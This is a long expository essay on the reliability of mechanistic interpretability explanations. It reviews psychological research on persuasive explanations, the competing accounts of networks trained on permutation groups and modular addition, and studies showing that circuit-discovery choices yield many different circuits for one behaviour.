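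| Prosecution evidence | Defense evidence | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

Rearranging the evidence changed the conviction rate by 47 percentage points. The order of both sides' evidence differed between these two conditions, so the figure combines the advantage to one side with the disadvantage to the other. Participants were also most confident in their verdict when they heard the evidence in story order.

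*What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) reports that mock jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defense story than after hearing none. If readers of interpretability papers react similarly, a proposed circuit would seem stronger when compared only with an implausible alternative than when presented with none.

Hastie also describes 20 students who thought aloud about claims for damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative of the events. Twelve considered whether the defendant's action had caused the injury, and seven of these clearly did so by imagining the case without that action. They applied this test to actions that were already important in their story. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who uses a story to choose which components to ablate may never test a component that the story leaves out.

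Interpretability papers usually present their findings in roughly story order. Wang and colleagues searched backward from the output, but they describe a three-step algorithm that runs forward from the names, so a reviewer who judges the claim from the text alone doesn't have to put the story together. This order is sensible because it is the order in which the model computes. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that it also makes the evidence more persuasive, but they did not test researchers. There is little evidence even about trial judges. Hastie and Pennington observed four, who also built narratives but spent much more time than jurors on credibility and the strength of inferences.

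### The appeal of smaller parts

An explanation can also seem better because it mentions the parts that make something up. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and others asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge," in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

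Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not to 48 neuroscience experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when the irrelevant neuroscience was added.

The effect may not be specific to neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested explanations from six sciences on 147 online workers and 112 undergraduates. Half the participants read explanations with irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as hormones in an explanation of why lizards bob their heads. On a scale from −3 to 3, explanations averaged 1.26 with the extra information and 1.04 without it. Ratings were higher with the extra information in physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience and psychology, but the difference was clearly significant only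 in psychology, and it reversed in social science. The quality of the explanation had a much larger effect, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53.

The evidence for this general preference for reductive explanations, which explain things by smaller parts or more basic processes, now looks weaker. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that failed to reproduce it with similar and sometimes identical materials. The original effect, for neuroscience explanations, has more support. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect in laypeople.

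Väth and colleagues also ran a preregistered online study. Each participant rated four explanations, two good and two bad, with irrelevant neuroscience in one of each pair. The team had planned for 1,000 participants but analyzed 430, whose expertise ranged from no high school diploma to a research post in neuroscience. As in 2008, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But good explanations averaged only 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, again on a scale from −3 to 3. The study found no significant evidence that experts told them apart better than other participants did, and some experts gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that merely restated the result.

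*Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), which recruited 580 people with graduate training, found experts more discerning. Väth and colleagues report that its expert participants rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, though individual ratings varied widely.

The 2008 result gives some reason to think that interpretability researchers, as experts, would not be swayed by irrelevant technical detail. But the neuroscientists in that study were judging details their field already knew to be uninformative, whereas nobody yet knows which details of a newly found circuit matter. The purpose of interpretability is also to explain behavior by smaller parts, so it is hard to recognize when researchers favor such explanations too much.

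General scientific training may not be enough to protect readers from the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience. In Väth and colleagues' statistical model, the boost from irrelevant neuroscience disappears somewhere between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience. The exact point is uncertain because the model assumes that the boost changes by the same amount from each level of expertise to the next. Mathematics may have a similar appeal outside its field. Weisberg and colleagues cite a study in which bogus mathematical terms raised people's ratings of research abstracts in biology and social science. A machine learning researcher who reads an explanation based on unfamiliar mathematics may therefore be closer to a novice than to an expert.

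### Multiplying permutations with matrices

One dispute in interpretability involves the mathematics of permutations, which are ways to rearrange objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. Carrying out one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product, and every permutation can be undone by a permutation. Because of properties like these, the 120 permutations form a group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to give the product of any two permutations, a task with 14,400 possible inputs.

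The networks have one hidden layer. Each neuron in it adds two numbers, one for each permutation, and outputs the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative (a rule called ReLU). This output raises or lowers the score of each of the 120 possible answers.

Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks with representation theory, which assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each member of a group. Multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the product. According to their explanation, the network works in three steps:

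1. It converts the two permutations, a and b, into matrices.
2. It multiplies these to get the matrix for the product, ab.
3. For each candidate answer c, it multiplies the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, the trace, is c's score.

If c is the right answer, the last multiplication gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For one set of matrices, the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that c and the right answer send to the same place. The right answer therefore scores 4, while a wrong answer scores at most 2 because two different permutations of five objects can agree on at most three of them.

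The evidence for this explanation was detailed. The traces for two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. One set was the standard representation, and the other was a simpler one that records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. When the team replaced the network's scores with this approximation, its loss on test examples fell by 70%, so the remaining variation seemed to be noise. The numbers that the network uses to encode permutations filled 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, exactly as many as the two representations need. The team also extracted the product's matrix from the neurons' activity. Ablating the parts that should matter under this explanation destroyed performance, while ablating the parts that should be noise did no harm and often helped.

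### Multiplying permutations with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup for permutations of five and six objects and reached "completely different conclusions". They noticed that a neuron's input from a permutation usually took only a few values. For example, every permutation that moves the last object to second place might produce the same value. Such a set of permutations is a coset.

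In their explanation, the network does not multiply matrices. Its neurons check simple facts about the product, such as whether it moves the last object to first place. A neuron can do this by adding one number from each row of this table, which uses the values in one of the paper's examples:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the first permutation moves the last object | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
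| Where the second permutation finds the object that it moves to first place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The product moves the last object to first place only if the first permutation puts that object in the place from which the second permutation moves an object to first place. The two numbers cancel only in that case. Suppose the first permutation moves the last object to place 2, and the second moves the object in place 4 to first place. The total is −2 − 2 = −4, which ReLU turns into 0, while a partner neuron with the opposite signs outputs 4. Both neurons are inactive only when the product moves the last object to first place, so if either is active, that is evidence against every answer that moves it there. With five objects, there are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and knowing whether the product makes each of these moves is enough to identify it.

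Stander and colleagues found this pattern in almost every neuron and wrote that they had completely reverse engineered the network. They also wrote that their disagreement with Chughtai and colleagues showed how hard it is to be confident in such conclusions, even for a simple task. Both teams had a coherent explanation and had tested it with causal interventions.

### What each explanation missed

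In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described the neurons correctly. In every network Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined, each neuron's weights came from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and were roughly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Neither explanation fully described how the neurons work together.

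Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained why the network would learn numbers that cancel only in the right cases, when many other numbers would cancel in those cases and in some of the wrong ones too. They also said little about how strongly each neuron should affect each answer.

A small set of points connects the two accounts. In the standard representation for four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix permutes them. For five objects, each matrix permutes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A neuron that measures one point's position along a fixed direction can therefore receive only five values, which is why neurons built from matrices are constant on cosets.

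The points also explain how the network finds the answer. Call the fixed direction "up" and suppose that the five points are at heights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the values in the table. Each candidate answer differs from the right one by some permutation of the points. In this case, Wu and colleagues' formula for the scores reduces, up to a constant and a scale factor, to

score = −(sum of the distances by which that permutation raises points)

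A candidate that differs from the right answer by swapping the points at heights 2 and 0 raises one of them by 2, so it scores −2. Swapping the highest and lowest points gives −8. The right answer moves no points and scores 0. Every other candidate raises at least one point, so it scores lower. The network can compute this with 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of points, without ordinary matrix multiplication.

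This explanation also accounts for a result that had puzzled researchers. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned the standard representation much more often than a variant whose matrices are the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the variant needs at least ten points instead of five, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all the representations of this group, how often networks learned a representation correlated with the number of points it needs, not with the size of its matrices.

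### A proof as a test

The new explanation is at least as coherent as the earlier ones, so choosing between them required another test. Wu and colleagues reasoned that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. They built an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated how much higher the right answer scores than the others. Then they calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than this difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

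The size of the guarantee depends on how closely the explanation describes the real weights. A program that assumed the explanation was true would not give a valid guarantee, because every departure of the weights from the explanation has to count against the lead. Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

| Basis for the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
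|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | – |
| New explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half, a split that the average doesn't show. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 of them did not fit their explanation. In some, the direction for measuring height varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron. For the other 55 networks, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7%.

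The zero guarantee for the coset explanation is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because someone has to translate an explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions where the coset explanation left details open. The earlier explanations were too incomplete to yield a useful guarantee on their own, but their observations could still be true. A high guarantee is much more informative, because a wrong account of the weights would be very unlikely to produce one.

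Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these causal tests was therefore weak support for the explanation, although failing them could have counted strongly against it. The proofs, in contrast, exposed gaps in Wu and colleagues' own account. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, and only the proofs' failure to guarantee accuracy showed that many of the networks worked in some other way.

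### The clock and the pizza

A related dispute concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 is 3. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered a network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113. Their explanation, later called the clock algorithm, is that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles.

To do this, the network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. It then combines the values for a and b to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), and scores each candidate c by

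score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest when c equals a + b, because the cosine of 0 is 1. The network repeats this for several values of w and adds the results, so the right answer gets a high score for every w while the wrong answers' scores vary. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their matrix algorithm, because a rotation of the circle is a 2 × 2 matrix whose trace is twice the cosine of the angle.

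Anyone who has read a clock can follow this explanation, but it is not the only way to do the task. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues described the "pizza" algorithm, in which the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the average is the midpoint of a straight line between the two hours:

| Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the center |
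|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 3 o'clock | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 3 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 3 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 0 + 6 | None | 0 |
| 9 + 9 | 9 o'clock | 1 |

All five sums come to 6 on the clock, and all five midpoints lie on one line through the center, like a cut through a pizza. The network can therefore find the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. The scores are roughly

score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

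The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. For 0 + 6 the distance is 0, so the network has to use other values of w. The second factor is the clock's score.

According to the formulas, the right answer's lead should depend on the difference between a and b if a network uses the pizza algorithm, but not if it uses the clock algorithm. A researcher who looked only for circles in how the network represents numbers could not tell the algorithms apart, because circles appear in both cases. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks used the clock, others used the pizza, and some combined several procedures. Small changes to the architecture or training could affect which one a network learned.

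According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and others found in 2024 that the ReLU neurons in such networks carry out the trigonometry by approximating an integral, with each neuron contributing a small part of the sum. This gave them an efficient way to put limits on the network's error. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that the apparently different solutions to modular addition share a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of numbers, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set. If so, the clock and pizza algorithms can differ at the level of neurons and still be the same at a more general level, so which algorithm the network uses depends on the level of detail being described.

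### Just-so stories

Critics sometimes use the term "just-so story" for an explanation that fits the known facts but has not been tested further. The term comes from Rudyard Kipling's tales, such as the one about how the leopard got its spots. Interpretability researchers tell such a story when they inspect a network, devise a procedure that fits what they have seen, and then treat the fit as confirmation. Wu and colleagues describe a lack of rigorous evaluation as a major criticism of the field, where many papers rely on human intuition to judge explanations.

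The best reply is that some simple algorithms have passed detailed tests. The matrix algorithm predicts the scores of all 120 answers for each of the 14,400 pairs of permutations, and Chughtai and colleagues could compare those predictions with the network's output without looking inside it. An invented explanation would be unlikely to match so many scores so closely. Wu and colleagues' guarantees go further because they cover the weights of particular networks.

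These successes support some parts of the explanations more than others. The close match in scores was good evidence that the matrices' traces describe the network's outputs, but it could not show how the neurons produced those scores, the part that the explanation left incomplete. The more general claim that all networks trained on the task work this way also has to hold for networks like the 45 that did not fit Wu and colleagues' account.

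Small mathematical tasks are also favorable cases. Stander and colleagues attribute much of the success of such projects to the networks developing a distinct circuit that reflects the true structure of the task. Mathematicians had worked out the theory of permutations long before networks were trained on them, so researchers knew what structures to look for and could calculate exactly what a proposed algorithm should output. No comparable theory exists for completing a sentence about Mary and John. The three-step procedure for that task predicts which name GPT-2 small will favor, but not by how much.

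## Whether another analyst would reach the same explanation

Researchers who look for the circuit behind a behavior usually publish only one. Someone else who studied the same model with equally reasonable settings might have found a different circuit, and readers can't judge how likely that is from a single result. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model of causal judgment, an explanation keeps its full strength if no rival comes to mind, so a circuit could look stronger because nobody computed the alternatives.

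Psychologists have faced a similar problem when analyzing data. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued that researchers can present almost anything as statistically significant if they can choose among defensible analyses without disclosing that they did so.

### The choices behind a circuit

Automated methods usually describe a circuit as a set of edges. An edge is a connection through which one component reads what an earlier component wrote. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. To find the edges behind a behavior, an analyst has to make several choices:

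| Choice | What the analyst decides |
|---|---|
| Discovery method | How to estimate the importance of each edge |
| Ablation | What replaces the signals on edges outside the circuit |
| Corrupted input | Which altered prompts supply the replacement signals |
| Metric | How to score what the circuit preserves |
| Size threshold | How high the score must be, and so how many edges to keep |
| Prompts | Which wording and which examples stand for the behavior |

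Researchers usually measure how similar two circuits are by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%. The measure depends heavily on the circuits' sizes. A 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 1% with it.

Researchers also measure faithfulness in several ways. They may report the share of the logit difference that the circuit keeps, the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's, or the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same answer.

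### 15,840 analyses of one task

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of each system. If a provider used a circuit to do this, a second analyst with the same model and software ought to reach a compatible conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether this would happen for GPT-2 small and the name task by running every combination of a set of defensible choices, a method called multiverse analysis.

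Mahale preregistered 18,480 combinations of options, each option taken from a published implementation. One of the software's seven discovery methods crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the size threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short claim about which part of the network was dominant (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

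The claim differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim (41.1% of the total) was that a distributed circuit in the early layers caused the behavior. The second most common (28.5%) was that a sparse circuit in the late layers caused it.

Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. About 87% of the claims about distributed circuits in early layers came from circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all received that same claim. Random circuits with at least 1,000 edges touch every head and MLP, and they also all received a single claim. For circuits that large, the claim may therefore reflect the program more than the model. Mahale also calculated how often claims differed when two analyses had something in common:

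| What the two analyses had in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Model and task only | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, for random circuits | 42.3% |

The circuits were thus more stable than random ones of equal size. The 27.5% is an average over very different cases. The claim differed in 34% to 58% of pairs at each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, but in none at 5,000 or 10,000 edges. When size was held constant and the claim was limited to the layers, it still differed in 27.1% of pairs.

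The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, but this low overlap partly reflects differences in circuit size. In 47% of the pairs, one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so the two could share at most 4%.

The metric had the largest influence on the claim, but most pairs still disagreed when it was fixed, so agreeing on one setting would not solve the problem. Circuit size depended mainly on other choices. Ablation and corrupted input together accounted for most of the variation in size, and the metric for less than 1%.

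The study covers one model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it. Mahale wrote the program that turns circuits into claims, and another author might have based the claims on something other than layers and size. Other ways of dividing circuits into size classes gave disagreement rates between 70% and 77%, so the choice of size classes matters little. The threshold rejected 78% of analyses that used one metric and almost none that used another, so more than half of the claims came from analyses that used the same metric.

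No human analysts took part. The grid weights every combination equally, including ones that nobody would choose, whereas real analysts often keep their software's defaults. The 73.2% is therefore not the probability that two researchers would disagree.

### Changing the prompts

Other models show similar instability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 samples from the same set of prompts, allowing repeats, and used each sample to search for a circuit. Pairs of these circuits overlapped by 56% on average. Circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped by 80%, which the team tentatively suggests as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

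Part of the variation comes from the model. When the team patched single edges exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. A fast estimate of the same effects often varied by more than the average size, so the estimate itself added noise.

Changing the settings could alter the circuit more than changing the prompts did. One task asks the model to complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of seven configurations produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. These six circuits' overlap with the most typical of the seven, used as a reference, ranged from 9% to 100%. Low overlap on the name task is less informative, because those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

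Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a repair for instability caused by the choice of examples. Their program repeats the search 1,000 times, randomly leaving out some examples each time, and keeps only the components that nearly every search selects. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, these choices would survive a limited number of changes to the examples:

number of changes = log(1.5 − required agreement) / log(chance of leaving out an example), rounded down

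The guarantee covers one change when the required agreement is 0.95 and each example has a 60% chance of being left out. Larger sets of examples allow stronger guarantees. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified and ordinary circuits both had perfect accuracy, but the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges.

The guarantee does not cover the metric, the ablation or the discovery method. In Mahale's grid, the choice of prompt sample affected the claim least. Certification can therefore stabilize the list of edges without making analysts who use different settings more likely to agree.

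### Using faithfulness to choose between circuits

If two analysts find different circuits, comparing faithfulness scores may not settle which one to keep, because the score depends on many of the same choices as the search. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly insignificant changes in method can strongly affect the score, and concluded that the score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

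Two analysts can score the same circuit differently because they average over prompts differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two methods. One divides the circuit's total logit difference by the model's total, and the other calculates this ratio for each prompt and averages the results. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 3.6 and −0.2. The first method gives 3.4/4.2, or 81%. The second gives 90% and −100%, which average to −5%. The paper argues that very poor scores on prompts where the model has little preference are artifacts of the metric, not serious defects in the circuit. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the name circuit is a ratio of averages, so it avoids this artifact, but it can hide complete failures on such prompts.

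Analysts also choose whether to keep only the selected edges or every edge that leaves a selected component. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the two options on a copying task in five Pythia models. Keeping all the outgoing edges raised the accuracy of a core set of edges by 22 to 85 percentage points. A reader could easily and mistakenly credit that improvement to the edges the search selected.

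Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two equally large circuits is also the better one. They ran four discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, and judged which circuit was better mainly by how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. The worse circuit scored as more faithful in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

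In those errors, the chosen circuit was worse by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average, or one or two prompts in 100, so many of the pairs were nearly tied. The two measures can also legitimately disagree, because a small shift in probabilities may change the top answer when two answers are close, while a larger shift elsewhere leaves it the same.

The errors were more serious when Geng and colleagues calculated faithfulness with zero ablation but judged the circuits with resample ablation, which takes replacement signals from other prompts. In one test using an artificial model that contains a known circuit, the zero-ablation score ranked altered circuits above the known one in 72% of comparisons, even though those circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The resample-ablation score did so in 1% of comparisons.

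Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it, which may disrupt one circuit more than another. They reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases by restoring some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. The search tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, so the result would be more convincing if they also reported how often the same search reverses correct rankings.

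Their standard for the better circuit also involves running the circuit with replaced signals, so it is itself a kind of faithfulness score. The results show that two reasonable scores often disagree, but they can show which circuit is closer to the mechanism only where the true circuit is known.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More prompts and better estimates would reduce some of these disagreements, but several explanations of a behavior may pass every test even with unlimited data, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in networks small enough to check nearly exhaustively.

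In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test example without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit could be read as a series of logic gates in 536 ways. Even one neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activity is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if an analyst treats any activity above 0 as "on", but AND if only 2 counts as "on".

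The team also worked in the other direction, starting from two procedures that compute XOR:

- Check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

Researchers searched for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps of each of two procedures. A match counted as perfect if changing those neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding steps. Both procedures had perfect matches, 159 in all. Larger networks generally had more explanations, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

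Two inputs that are each 0 or 1 give only four cases, so we should expect many procedures to agree on all of them. Networks trained on up to four functions at once had fewer explanations, which suggests that richer tasks narrow the range of possible explanations. But language models also have far more components that could match an explanation, and nobody can list all their circuits.

A related problem has appeared in Mamba-2, a language model design that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Gates control how strongly each token changes that summary. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found a set of heads whose gates respond especially strongly to the start-of-text marker. Ablating these heads greatly worsened predictions for the next few tokens. Ablating a second set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, had an effect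 at least as large. The results are compatible because a model can need both sets, but neither set's ablation effect justifies calling it "the" circuit.

Analysts who work with sparse autoencoder features may explain the same behavior differently because they have to choose the autoencoder's size before they test anything. Leask found that larger autoencoders contain features that smaller ones miss, so one analyst may attribute a model's answer to a feature that another analyst's autoencoder lacks. Their explanations need not conflict, since a broader feature in the smaller autoencoder may cover the same activity. But ablating the broader feature removes more than that activity, so the two analysts could reach different conclusions about how much the behavior depends on it.

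### Different circuits, one mechanism

The main reply to this is that a circuit describes only part of a mechanism, and several different circuits can describe the same mechanism. When a signal can take several routes through a network, a search that removes edges one by one has to keep some routes and drop others. Tiny differences in the prompts can change which routes it keeps.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this reply on a task in which a model has to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. They varied how common the words were in the training data while keeping the task the same. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted three circuits from each model under each of five conditions, for a total of 75. In the largest model, pairs of circuits overlapped by 38.5% on average when they were found with equally common words, and by 36.6%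 when they were found with words of different frequency. Most of the variation was therefore present even when word frequency stayed the same.

If the circuits used different mechanisms, a circuit found with rare words should do poorly on common ones. To test this, the team started with a core of edges present under all five conditions, then added edges from one condition. In the largest model, these edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points under their own condition and by 73.3 under the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

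The paper describes the added edges as unique to one condition, but it also reports that such edges contribute almost nothing. In every model, the gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the test may have added all of the circuit's remaining edges. If so, it shows that complete circuits work across conditions but provides little evidence about the edges unique to one. Transfer was also uneven in the largest model, where circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while those found with common words reached 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

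Other evidence doesn't depend on how the search chose edges. In the four larger models, the team copied activity at the last word from a prompt with rare words into one with common words, and vice versa. Each model then gave the answer from the prompt the activity came from at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts used words of similar frequency.

The team also checked that its method could detect different mechanisms by training small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six models. In these models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. However, the repeated-sequence task favors the reply, because the team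 chose it for requiring just one kind of computation.

### Do the two results conflict?

Mahale anticipated the reply that the circuits from the grid all carried out one mechanism, and tested it. If they did, they should tend to be right and wrong on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. Knowing where one circuit failed was almost no help in predicting where another would fail. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

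The test is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Circuit accuracy ranged from 95% down to 51% for some of the smallest circuits, which is about what guessing between two names would give. Circuits that fail at the task will disagree at random, whatever mechanism the full model uses. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for accurate circuits, which is better evidence for Mahale, but it would also fall toward 0 if the paired answers came from different prompts. The random seed determined which prompts each analysis used, and the paper does not describe how it matched prompts across analyses.

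Bayat Makou and colleagues report much higher agreement, from 78% to 93% in the four larger models, but their circuits were also more accurate. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. So the higher agreement isn't evidence that the circuits make the same errors. By this measure alone, the two studies may have found similar results.

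Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts and kept the discovery method and its settings fixed, while Mahale changed the settings. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Their results are compatible if a method finds interchangeable circuits when its settings stay fixed, but finds circuits that do only part of the task or fail at it under other settings. To test this, researchers could take only the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid and exchange activity between them, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did across prompts.

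For now, the reply explains why different lists of edges can describe the same mechanism. It does not justify a claim such as "this behavior happens in the early layers" when another defensible analysis places the behavior in the late layers.

### Whether uniqueness is needed

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The paper suggests that the expectation of a single explanation comes partly from a general human preference for coherent accounts and definite conclusions. The research it cites for this is on people in general, not interpretability researchers.

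If an explanation only has to be useful, two that make the same predictions are equally good, but the explanations in the XOR study agreed only on the tests that the team ran. Two circuits that behave identically on those tests may still respond differently to a new kind of prompt, or to an edit to a component that only one of them includes. Anyone planning such an edit needs to know which circuit describes the model.

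Mahale proposes that claims in official documentation be supported by a large majority of defensible analyses. Mahale considered thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%, but the most common claim in the grid had only 41% support. Such a rule would expose claims that depend on one analyst's settings, but it would not establish that a claim is true, since a regulator could produce perfect agreement by requiring everyone to use the same software with the same defaults. The size of the majority also depends on which analyses count as defensible, and whoever files the claim would have an interest in keeping that list short.

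## How researchers, reviewers and AI agents judge mechanistic claims

Mahale's program generated thousands of conclusions about one model, but nobody had to decide whether to believe them. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this decision by giving interpretability researchers the same claim with different evidence. In such an experiment, all of them might read that ablating head 9.9 lowers the logit difference, while only half also read that the head is a "name mover". Each would then rate how likely it is that the head causes the model's answer.

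In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend other tests with people. Participants can use an explanation to predict a model's behavior on new inputs or to propose a fix for its errors. Several participants can also explain the same component independently, so that researchers can measure their agreement. Barez and colleagues warn that expertise may confound the results, because an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in the model's subject, and vice versa. These tests measure whether an explanation is useful or consistent, but not why people accept it.

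A few studies of other questions have also measured the judgment of people who do this work. The six annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study often saw patterns in random sentences, and the two coders in Lin and Liu's audit often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The rest of the evidence is less direct.

### How biologists treat unexpected results

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes a year spent observing four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. Dunbar relied mainly on recordings of their weekly meetings, because the scientists often could not remember afterward how an idea had developed. If the same is true of interpretability researchers, asking them afterward would be a poor way to learn why they came to believe in a circuit.

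At four meetings of one laboratory, the scientists reported 22 results they had expected, 18 they had not, and 30 from exploratory experiments. The expected results prompted 23 exchanges among group members, about one per result, and the unexpected ones prompted 176, about ten per result. Ten of the unexpected results contradicted the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of those led to new hypotheses. The scientists ignored some unexpected results, mainly early in a project and when the result affected only a minor assumption.

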